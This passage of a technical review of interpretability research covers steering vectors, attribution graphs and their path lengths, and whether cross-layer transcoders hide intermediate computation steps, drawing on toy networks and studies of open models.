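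A crosscoder can't settle this either. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which reconstruct the same layers they read. An acausal crosscoder can use activity at layer 20 when computing a feature's strength at layer 5. The shared strength therefore describes what the layers have in common and doesn't show how one layer affected another.

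Causal connections also often join features with different meanings. One of Cao and colleagues' methods uses gradients to pick the feature with the largest estimated influence on the target. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the judge found only 8.6% of these pairs similar, compared with 68% of the pairs chosen by optimal transport. In Kendiukhov's gene-expression models, causally linked features have similar meanings more often. Among Geneformer's ablation edges between labelled features, 53% join features that share at least one biological label. But a layer-0 feature for DNA repair has a stronger effect on a layer-6 feature for the kinetochore, a structure used in cell division (d = −3.47), than on a layer-1 feature for the response to DNA damage (d = −1.87).

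Laptev and colleagues tested their matches by ablation, removing a feature's closest match before or within a layer and checking whether the feature after that layer switched off. Removing the closest match worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so similarity carries some causal information. Removing one match weakened a feature less when it had several active matches than when it had only one. Gradually reducing a match's strength did not weaken the feature in proportion, which the researchers take as a sign that the feature also depends on other routes.

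These tests support a causal link across a single layer, but as with the Geneformer edges, the subtraction may simply have persisted in the stream. Across more layers, researchers can use matches to choose which features to test, but they need an intervention to show whether those features are connected.

### What happens to a steering vector in later layers

Steering lets researchers follow a known change through the model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors to improve the maths performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each run trained one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains. One possible explanation is that an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model.

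To test this, they added the vector trained at layer i and measured the resulting shift in the stream at each later layer. They then calculated two averages over many tokens:

consistency = cosine(shift at this token, average shift over all tokens)

alignment = cosine(shift at this token, steering vector trained at that later layer)

In Qwen, consistency was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It then fell, but never below 0.3, and rose again in the last layers. In Llama, it was lowest in the middle layers. Alignment fell quickly in both models, until the shift was nearly at right angles to the later layer's own vector.

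One simple way to interpret the consistency figures is to treat each shift as the sum of a constant part and a part at right angles to it that varies randomly between tokens. A cosine of 0.8 then means that the varying part is 0.75 times as long as the constant part, and a cosine of 0.3 means 3.2 times as long. At the lowest point, the shifts would still share a common direction, but most of each shift would depend on the context, because the rest of the model responds differently to the same vector at different tokens.

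The low alignment rules out the idea that early vectors turn into later ones, but it doesn't show that the injected vector lost its direction. Showing that would require comparing the later shift with the injected vector itself. Vectors at right angles to each other can also have the same effect on behaviour. Sinii and colleagues tested for this by training two new vectors, at layers 14 and 15, that had to be at right angles to the originals. Neither matched the originals' performance. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

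Vectors from different layers can still have similar effects on the output, even when they take different paths through the model. In Qwen's final layer, the average shifts caused by vectors from all layers but the last have cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's vector is an exception, with a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. It works largely by making the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gives about three-quarters of the gain.

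### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

If layers convert a steering vector into something new, the vector should then become unnecessary. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one.

The researchers build their vectors from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They average the outputs of a few attention heads over these prompts and add the result to a prompt whose examples have scrambled answers. If the vector works, the model performs the task despite the scrambling.

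For a small vector v, the Jacobian account from earlier describes what subtraction leaves behind. By the later layer, the change has become

v + C · v

where C now combines the responses of all the layers in between. Subtracting v leaves C · v, the responses alone. If these already represent the task in a form that later layers can use, the model should still perform it.

Shih and colleagues added seven vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and seven to Llama 3.1 8B, across four word tasks, then subtracted each one at various later blocks. Subtracting early eliminated the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when they waited to subtract until blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. In the settings they examined most closely, they had added the vector at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. If they added the other vectors at similar depths, the models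 kept depending on them for roughly 10 to 17 blocks.

This suggests that the vector was carried forward rather than converted early into other signals. Many of the layers in between may still have each contributed a little, so that no early set of responses was enough. Sinii's results are compatible with this, since an injected vector can stay in the residual stream while context-dependent responses build up.

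The subtraction can also remove too much. Suppose the layers in between had erased 40% of the vector. Subtracting all of it would leave −0.4v, a push in the opposite direction, which might cancel a converted signal. Subtracting only what remains along v would avoid this problem. The vectors are also unnaturally large. In the two main settings, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activity on correct and scrambled prompts. When the researchers scaled them down to that typical length, the effect almost vanished, so ordinary features might behave differently as they pass through the layers.

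The same paper contains a clearer case of later layers using a stored value. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of a state at layer 12 without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. In the first version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The value therefore remained available in some form for about ten layers before attention read it, but the experiment doesn't show whether it kept the same direction across those layers.

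### Measuring the later response with SAEs

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, studied a steering vector that pushes Llama 3.1 8B towards asking a certain type of question. Morise added the vector after layer 16 at a single token and used separate SAEs to record which features fired at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. At each layer, Morise compared the firing rates with those on a set of example questions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.

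At every layer, the divergence followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as the vector's strength changed. The strength that brought the activity closest to the example questions was similar at all five layers. The effect on the questions' features therefore persisted for at least 15 layers. But each SAE has a different set of features, so the sizes of the divergences can't be compared between layers, and the curves don't show how much the effect faded. They also don't show whether the effect came from carrying or conversion, because a vector that stayed unchanged in the residual stream would also produce a smooth response at every layer.

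Morise also looked for an effect at the next token and found little at layer 16. The architecture probably guarantees this result, because if the vector enters after layer 16, only the attention blocks from layer 17 upwards can pass it to the next token. Measurements at layer 20 or above could show whether they do. Noël's ablations suggest they might, since layer-12 features in Gemma-2-2B still had about a third of their effect three tokens later.

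### Steering at several layers

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) steer at several layers at once in *CircuitSteer*, partly because later layers may undo a push made at only one. Their method links features at successive SAE layers when both are active on the same prompts and their directions are similar. It keeps the links that are more common when the model shows a particular behaviour, averages the linked features' directions at each layer, and adds each average at its own layer. The researchers describe the links as approximations of causal influence.

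The most direct comparison in the CircuitSteer results uses a simpler steering method, which adds the average difference in activity between two sets of prompts. On a standard set of toxic prompts, applying this method at several layers instead of one increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.022 to 0.070 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.090 to 0.114 in Llama 3.1 8B. Using several layers did not help on a task that suppresses anger in Gemma's text (0.041, compared with 0.046 for one layer). CircuitSteer reduced toxicity by 0.113 on the toxic prompts in Gemma, but with clearly higher perplexity than either version of the simpler method.

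Laptev and colleagues also got better results by suppressing a topic across several layers. They suggest that removing the topic early lets later layers recover general linguistic information, much as in self-repair. That would help the model stay fluent, but it isn't evidence that later layers restore a suppressed topic. Steering at more layers can work better even if later layers undo nothing, because it may add a larger total push or reach features that a single vector misses. To test for recovery, a researcher would have to measure whether the residual stream moves back towards its original state between interventions.

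### Carried forward or re-derived?

Two studies draw opposite conclusions about what happens to information between layers. *From Edges to Depth* argues that a vision transformer partly re-derives scene depth (how far away things are) at each layer. Kendiukhov argues that Geneformer propagates and transforms biological information rather than re-deriving it at each layer. The studies use different models, inputs and interventions, so both could be right, but neither experiment distinguishes re-deriving information from propagating it.

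The vision study found that swapping depth values between images had less effect at each later layer. Each swap changed the activations only along the direction that a depth probe reads at that layer, and a separate probe at each later layer measured how much of the effect remained. The paper argues that the effect should stay close to 100% if the layers simply carried the value forward. A swap at layer 5 kept 54% of its effect after one layer and 17% after four, so the paper concludes that later layers overwrote the value and recomputed it.

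Each layer's probe reads its own direction. If the probe directions at layers 5 and 6 have a cosine of 0.54 and the two probes use the same scale, a swap made at layer 5 would appear to keep only 54% of its effect at layer 6, even if nothing had changed it in between. The effect could also appear to shrink because later layers erased the swapped value without restoring the original, or because the later probes read depth from parts of the stream that the swap left alone.

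Kendiukhov's evidence is that removing a layer-0 feature still affects features at layer 17. If later layers fully recovered the lost information from another source, the removal should have no effect there. However, removing a feature so early also removes it from everything later layers could use to re-derive it, so the effect can persist whether the model carries the information forward or repeatedly re-derives it. The counts would also include an effect that later layers had mostly repaired, as long as the remaining effect was consistent across cells.

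A better experiment would change a value in the middle of the model and run the later layers twice. In the first run, the researcher holds the outputs of all later attention blocks and MLPs at their original values, so the change stays in the stream unaltered. In the second run, the later layers recompute those outputs from the changed stream. Suppose a probe reads the depth of an image patch as 5 metres and the researcher changes the stored value to 2. In the first run, a later probe's reading might fall by 2.4 metres instead of 3, because its direction has turned from the first probe's. If the reading also falls by 2.4 metres in the second run, the later layers have not altered the value, but if it hardly falls, they have undone the change.

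Re-derivation would bring the reading back towards 5 metres, the value for that image, while erasure would move it towards the same neutral value for every image. Blocking attention to the other patches would show whether the restored value came from them.

Adding Shih's later subtraction separates conversion as well. The table gives the expected results if only one process is at work.

| Process | Free run compared with the frozen run | If the researcher undoes the change a few layers later |
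|---|---|---|
| Carrying | The changed value remains | The effect on the output disappears, unless later layers have already used the value |
| Conversion | Other features change, and the original direction may fade | The effect on the output remains |
| Re-derivation | The original value returns | There is little effect left to remove |

A real feature may combine these processes, so the size of each change matters as well as the pattern. For example, if the reading fell by 2.4 metres in the frozen run and by 1.2 metres in the free run, later layers would have undone half of the change.

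## How many steps do attribution graphs find between input and output?

Most of the experiments described so far change one feature, vector or layer and measure the effects. An attribution graph covers thousands of features at once and links the words of a single prompt to the model's choice of the next token. Researchers can count the steps, or edges, along a route between the two, and this number is the route's path length.

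### Building the graph

The graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. On its own, a replacement model drifts away from the original because each layer's reconstruction errors feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors, and the error at every layer and token, which is the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model reuses the recorded weights and divisors and adds each error back as a constant. This construction guarantees that its activity and output match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models would respond in the same way to a change.

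The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. Each feature gets one node for every token where it is active, and each layer gets one error node at each token. In a 36-layer model with 360 active features per token, a 20-token prompt produces 7,200 feature nodes and 720 error nodes.

Each edge measures a direct effect. For per-layer transcoders, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

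edge(s → t) = a(s) · d(s) · J · r(t)

where a(s) is the source's strength, d(s) is the direction it writes and r(t) is the direction the target reads. The matrix J carries a vector from the source's layer and token to the target's. It is a Jacobian like the ones in the account of small changes, but it includes only the residual stream and attention with its recorded weights. It leaves out the MLPs because the features now do their work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both images and text.

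A CLT feature writes at several layers, so its edge adds up everything it writes before the target reads:

edge(s → t) = a(s) · [ d(s→ℓ₁) · J(ℓ₁→t) + d(s→ℓ₂) · J(ℓ₂→t) + … ] · r(t)

Here ℓ₁ is the source's own layer, and the sum ends at the layer just below the target's. Suppose the source has a strength of 2. For each unit of strength, its output at its own layer adds 0.3 to the target's input, and its outputs at the next two layers add 0.1 each. The edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0.

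With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, so a feature's input before that threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what attention moved between tokens but not what determined the attention pattern.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one of Ameisen's examples, a user asks for malware in garbled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

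### From edges to influence

A feature can also affect the output through other features, so the next step is to combine the edges into routes. Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the total of the absolute values entering the same target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix, A, is the share of a target's input that comes from a given source.

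The entries of A² give the influence of all two-edge routes. Each one multiplies the shares along a route and adds up the routes between the same two nodes. A³ does the same for three-edge routes, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + …

This sum has finitely many nonzero terms because every edge leads to a higher layer. Ameisen's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 layers of features. The longest route runs from a token through one feature in each of those layers to the output, and has 18 edges. A¹⁹ and all higher powers are therefore zero, and the sum equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which a computer can calculate directly.

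Suppose a graph has one token e, two features f1 and f2, and one error node. Feature f1 gets all its input from e. Feature f2 gets 0.7 of its input from f1, 0.1 from e and 0.2 from the error node. The output gets 0.5 of its input from f2, 0.3 from f1 and 0.2 from e.

| Route | Edges | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| e → output | 1 | 0.2 |
| e → f1 → output | 2 | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| e → f2 → output | 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
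| e → f1 → f2 → output | 3 | 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| error → f2 → output | 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The influence from e is 0.2 at length 1, 0.35 at length 2 and 0.35 at length 3, or 0.9 in total. The mean path length from the token is

(0.2 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 3) / 0.9 ≈ 2.17

The other 0.1 comes from the error node. The influence of tokens and errors always sums to 1, because each node's input shares sum to 1 and every route traced backwards ends at a token or an error node.

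Because the calculation uses absolute values, routes that nearly cancel can still have a large influence. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is only 1, but the two sources get shares of 5/9 and 4/9. An influence of 0.35 therefore does not mean that the route produced 35% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give the first source in this example all the credit.

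### How much of the influence comes from features

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows Ameisen's definitions of two scores that measure how much of a graph its features explain. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence that starts at the tokens, and so runs through features all the way to the output. In the example it is 0.9.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For every feature and for the output, it takes the share of input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the example, f1 has an influence of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and f2 has 0.5, while the output itself counts as 1. Only f2 receives input from an error node, so

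completeness = (0.65 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (0.65 + 0.5 + 1) = 2.05 / 2.15 ≈ 0.95

The denominator, 2.15, is also the mean length of all five routes, including the one from the error node. This is not a coincidence. A node's influence on the output equals the combined influence of the routes that pass through it, so adding up the weights counts each route once for every edge it has. It follows that

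mean length of all routes = (1 − replacement) / (1 − completeness)

The unexplained share of the influence equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average share of each step's input that comes from errors. Two graphs with equally good features at each step will therefore have different replacement scores if one has longer routes.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before they read it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to the node it points to by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability. *circuit-tracer*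 (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for building these graphs, uses the same thresholds by default, while Palit and colleagues keep 95% of the edge influence.

Pruning typically keeps about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The table shows how the node threshold affects one graph, for a prompt with an acronym for the 18-layer model to complete. The completeness score counts input from pruned nodes as error.

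| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A path survives pruning only if all its nodes and edges do, so long paths are more likely to disappear than short ones. Step counts from a pruned graph may therefore be too low. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring path lengths before pruning.

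### Shorter routes with cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model. Each had 10 million features in total.

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from the tokens | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 are averages over many prompts or describe a single one. They appear in a table beside links to the graphs for one prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The two scores are ambiguous in the same way, since they appear beside the graphs for a sentence about telephone interviews. The paper also plots influence by path length, averaged over a set of prompts, and the CLT's paths are shorter there too, so the direction of the difference is better established than its exact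 size.

The completeness scores are almost equal. With either kind of transcoder, an influential node gets about a fifth of its input from errors. The large gap in replacement scores must therefore come mostly from the number of steps, since a longer route has more chances to run into an error. The formula gives a mean of about 2.0 steps for the CLT (0.39/0.20) and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders (0.63/0.22). These means are lower than 2.3 and 3.7 because they include routes that start at error nodes, which can appear at any layer.

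The average of 3.7 may also be too low, because it covers only routes from the tokens, which carry 37% of the influence, and errors weaken long routes more than short ones. If every node takes 20% of its input from errors, a two-edge route keeps 0.8² = 64% of the influence it would have without errors, and a seven-edge route keeps 0.8⁷ = 21%. Errors remove more of the influence in the per-layer graphs, so better dictionaries would probably widen the gap between the two methods.

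The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", is an example of where the extra steps come from. Its per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, the whole path collapses into features at layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues describe this chain as amplification, which keeps a signal from shrinking relative to the growing residual stream. Each per-layer transcoder needs its own Copenhagen feature to imitate its MLP's contribution to the amplification, while one CLT feature can imitate the contributions of many layers.

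The shorter CLT graph is easier to read and less fragile. If one of the seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph were missing from its layer's dictionary, an error node would take its place and the trace would stop there. But the per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so its shorter route may not be the one the model takes.

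### Estimates for open models

More recent work reports scores for models that anyone can download. Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and built graphs for 100 prompts. The CLTs differ in how they choose active features. The best one ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can have more active features.

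Across the four CLTs, the replacement score ranges from 0.58 to 0.62 and the completeness score from 0.89 to 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues don't report path lengths, but the formula gives an estimated mean of 3.8 to 4.0 steps for each CLT. The formula is exact for a single graph, but applying it to averages gives more weight to prompts with less complete graphs. The estimate also assumes that the completeness calculation followed the written definition. If the calculation instead included tokens and error nodes in the average as fully explained, the true mean would be exactly one step lower.

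The best Qwen CLT and Ameisen's CLT have nearly the same replacement score, but they arrive at it differently:

| Model | Unexplained influence | Error share per step | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen's 18-layer model | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.38 | 0.098 | 3.9 |

The Qwen graphs lose about half as much at each step but have about twice as many steps. Qwen also has twice as many layers, which may explain the extra steps. But the two CLTs also differ in size (about 1.2 million features for Qwen, against 10 million), training data and number of active features, and any of these could change the length of the routes. A fair test of whether the number of steps grows with depth would require training matching CLTs on models of the same family with different depths.

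Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores suggest a mean of roughly four steps, but they are rounded too coarsely for a reliable estimate, and the mean could be anywhere from about three to more than five.

Replacement scores also depend on how many features are active. One of Zhuo's CLTs reconstructs the MLP outputs worst of the four but has the second-highest replacement score. The researchers attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which give influence more routes that avoid the error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes the extreme case, a graph built from all of a model's original neurons. Its score is 1.0 because nothing is left to reconstruct, but it would be far too large to read. Comparisons of replacement scores are therefore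 most informative when the number of active features is the same.

### Few steps can span many layers

Path length is measured in edges, and reach in layers. A route from a token through features in layers 1 and 2 to the output has three edges, and so does a route through features in layers 1 and 16. Since every route from a token to the output passes through the whole model, an average of 2.3 edges per route in an 18-layer model implies that an edge typically spans about eight layers. With per-layer transcoders, the average is 3.7 edges, so the typical span is about five layers.

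The steps are not always evenly spaced. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through three later groups of features. One promotes an acronym with an A in the right place, the next promotes "DA", and the last promotes the full "DAG". All three groups are in layer 13 or above, so several steps fall in the last third of the model.

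An edge can also connect layers near opposite ends of a model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and traced what determines the language of the next word. It depends partly on a small set of features in the final layers, which get their information from early features and from the tokens themselves. In a 12-layer model, such a connection can cross most of the layers in a single step.

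Whether a long edge shows long reach depends on the kind of transcoder. In a per-layer graph, an edge from layer 2 to layer 16 means that the layer-16 feature reads something layer 2 wrote, either from the residual stream or after attention has moved it, so the effect is direct across 14 layers. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, most of the same edge could come from what the layer-2 feature writes at layer 15, the layer before the target. The edge therefore does not show that anything the original model wrote at layer 2 lasted until layer 16.

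A graph can also omit effects that an ablation would reveal. Influence includes only routes that end at the chosen output, so a feature that changes many later features has little influence if none of them matters for the next token. Inactive features have no nodes by default. Ameisen and colleagues found features for "can't answer" that stay off because features for familiar names suppress them. Removing the name features could switch the "can't answer" features on, which a measurement of reach would include, but the graph for the original prompt does not show the connection.

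### How widely cross-layer features write

The length of CLT routes depends on how many layers each feature writes to. Ameisen and colleagues describe this variation only in words, reporting that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share of each feature's squared decoder weight that goes to later layers in the public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This share is generally above 0.8 for features that do not resemble a single neuron. It is around 0.5 for a separate group of features in late layers that closely match individual neurons.

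A share of 0.8 isn't especially high, because most layers have many others above them. Gemma's 26 layers are numbered from 0, so a layer-6 feature can write to 20 layers, and if it wrote equally to all of them, 19/20 or 95% would go to later layers. For a layer-18 feature, the figure would be 7/8, or 88%. The measure also counts the next layer and the last layer the same, so a feature that writes only to its own layer and the next could have the same share as one that writes to the end of the model, although the second could shorten routes far more.

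Zhuo's best CLT gives indirect evidence that some features write far ahead. Its 360 active features can be in any of Qwen's 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. Most of the middle layers have 12 to 14, but the last has only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to features from earlier layers, which partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. The selection rule may also contribute, because it ranks features by the combined size of everything they write, at their own layer and all later ones, and a feature in the last layer can write only to that layer.

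## Do cross-layer transcoders hide steps that the model takes?

When a CLT feature in layer 5 writes to layer 15, several layers of the original model may each be adding more of the same feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that one CLT feature replaced. Merging these copies makes the graph easier to read. But layer 5 may instead compute an intermediate result that a layer in between turns into something new, while the CLT predicts the final result directly from the starting information. The graph then leaves out a step that the model takes.

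Palit and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) as a way to distinguish new features from those carried forward. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that CLT training can hide this difference. That would matter most to a researcher who wants to know whether a model calculates an answer or has memorised it, because a graph without intermediate steps makes calculation look like memorisation.

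### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is true if a differs from b and c also differs from d. The network has a residual stream and two MLP layers but no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

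f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| Input | Number of cases | e + f + g + h | i |
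|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed each layer's output perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the real circuit. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and are active only when the answer is true.

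With enough features and enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in the second layer and used eight in the first layer instead. Four of them each activate on one of the four true inputs and write all the results for that input, including i. The other four each activate when one pair matches and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT is effectively a lookup table, and its graph has edges from the inputs straight to i but none from e, f, g and h to i.

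In the real network, i depends entirely on those four values. Ablating the second-layer neuron destroys the answer, and so does cutting the connection between the two layers. Cutting the connection is the better test because it would change nothing if the two layers were independently adding parts of one feature, while ablating the neuron would still remove the second layer's part.

A one-layer formula can give the same answers as this network on every training input. For example:

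ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term detects one of the four true inputs. The formula gives the same output as the network on all 16 inputs but differs on some others. For example, if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, then e is 2 and the network outputs 1, but the formula gives 0.

Ameisen and colleagues had warned that a CLT could reconstruct a model's activity perfectly while using different mechanisms from the model. They hoped to reduce the risk by training on varied data and making the CLT reconstruct every layer instead of only the final output. In the toy network, the training data covered every valid input and the CLT reconstructed both layers, but it still skipped a step that the network takes.

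### Why training favours the shortcut

CLT training penalises active features. For the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty is

λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖w‖ · a )

where a is a feature's strength, w is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The sum runs over all features in all layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the length of w is √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 9. Spreading one feature over many layers is therefore cheaper than using a new feature in each.

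The tanh function makes the difference larger because it levels off at 1. Suppose c · ‖w‖ · a is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, so its penalty is 0.964 (leaving out λ). Adding an equally long decoder for a second layer multiplies ‖w‖ by √2 and raises the penalty by 0.029, to 0.993. A second feature of the same size would add another 0.964. TopK CLTs keep a fixed number of features active instead of using a penalty, so they don't penalize an extra decoder at all.

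A shortcut can incur a small penalty even if it needs many features, because the penalty depends only on the active ones. Shallow networks usually need far more features than deep ones. If the toy problem had ten pairs instead of two, the two-layer network would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features just for the true inputs. Only one of those features would be active on any true input, so the main limit is the size of the dictionary. A CLT could therefore more easily use a lookup table to replace a computation that has few common inputs than one whose inputs vary widely. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for many of the problems that language models solve.

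Lookup tables do appear in graphs of language models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discuss how models add numbers in a 2025 comparison of circuit-tracing methods. Other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of inputs. The graphs may describe each sum correctly while missing the structure that all the sums share.

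Skipping a step that the model takes can also raise a CLT's replacement score. The shorter route loses less influence to errors if the error at each remaining step stays the same. Part of the CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders on this score could therefore come from skipping steps. Draye and colleagues tried training CLTs directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy, but even stable training on this score would reward skipped steps.

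### Early layers do more of the work in CLTs

If CLTs replace later computation with early features, the early layers should have more active features than the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on GPT-2 small, using about 10,000 features per layer, with an average of 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with a single loss summed over all layers, so joint training alone can't explain the difference.

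The pattern is weaker in the larger model Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on this model with JumpReLU, the same type of activation function as in the GPT-2 experiment. The number of active features ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer, but it peaked at layer 16 of 36. The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had ten active features, the CLT left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

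Early layers still had more features than this difficulty would suggest. In the best Qwen CLT, layer 3 had 13.8 active features, nearly as many as layer 16, the highest at 14.4. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to an incentive to use early features, which can write to all later layers with little added penalty. In Qwen, this incentive seems to move features toward earlier layers without concentrating most of them in the first.

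The second test measures how much each layer contributes to attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet. The text of the study gives their number as 60, while the caption of the graph gives 45. For each layer n, the researchers calculated

share(n) = (positive edge weight from features in layers 0 to n) / (positive edge weight from features in all layers)

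For per-layer transcoders, the share rose at a roughly even rate through the model. For the cross-layer transcoder, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

This result is weaker evidence of skipped steps than it looks. A CLT assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where that feature reads. If an early feature persists and later layers simply strengthen it, the CLT by design assigns the whole chain to the early layer, and the curve would jump in the same way. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so other differences in training may have contributed. The researchers call the evidence indirect and acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

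CLT graphs do contain some intermediate steps, such as the groups of acronym features that Ameisen and colleagues found between "Analytics" and "DAG". So shortcuts don't replace every intermediate step, but these experiments don't show how common shortcuts are.

### The MIT licence

The MIT software licence, which appears in many code repositories, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the text up to "or" and traced why it predicts "sell".

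The per-layer graph contained two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes any form of the word "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they make "sell" almost certain. According to this graph, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even on a text it has memorised, and a few features specific to the licence adjust the result.

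The researchers tested whether the verb-list features are general, using 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated at the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and none of those without. Steering against the features changed the prediction on the licence from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence with a similar list of verbs, the same steering shifted the prediction towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

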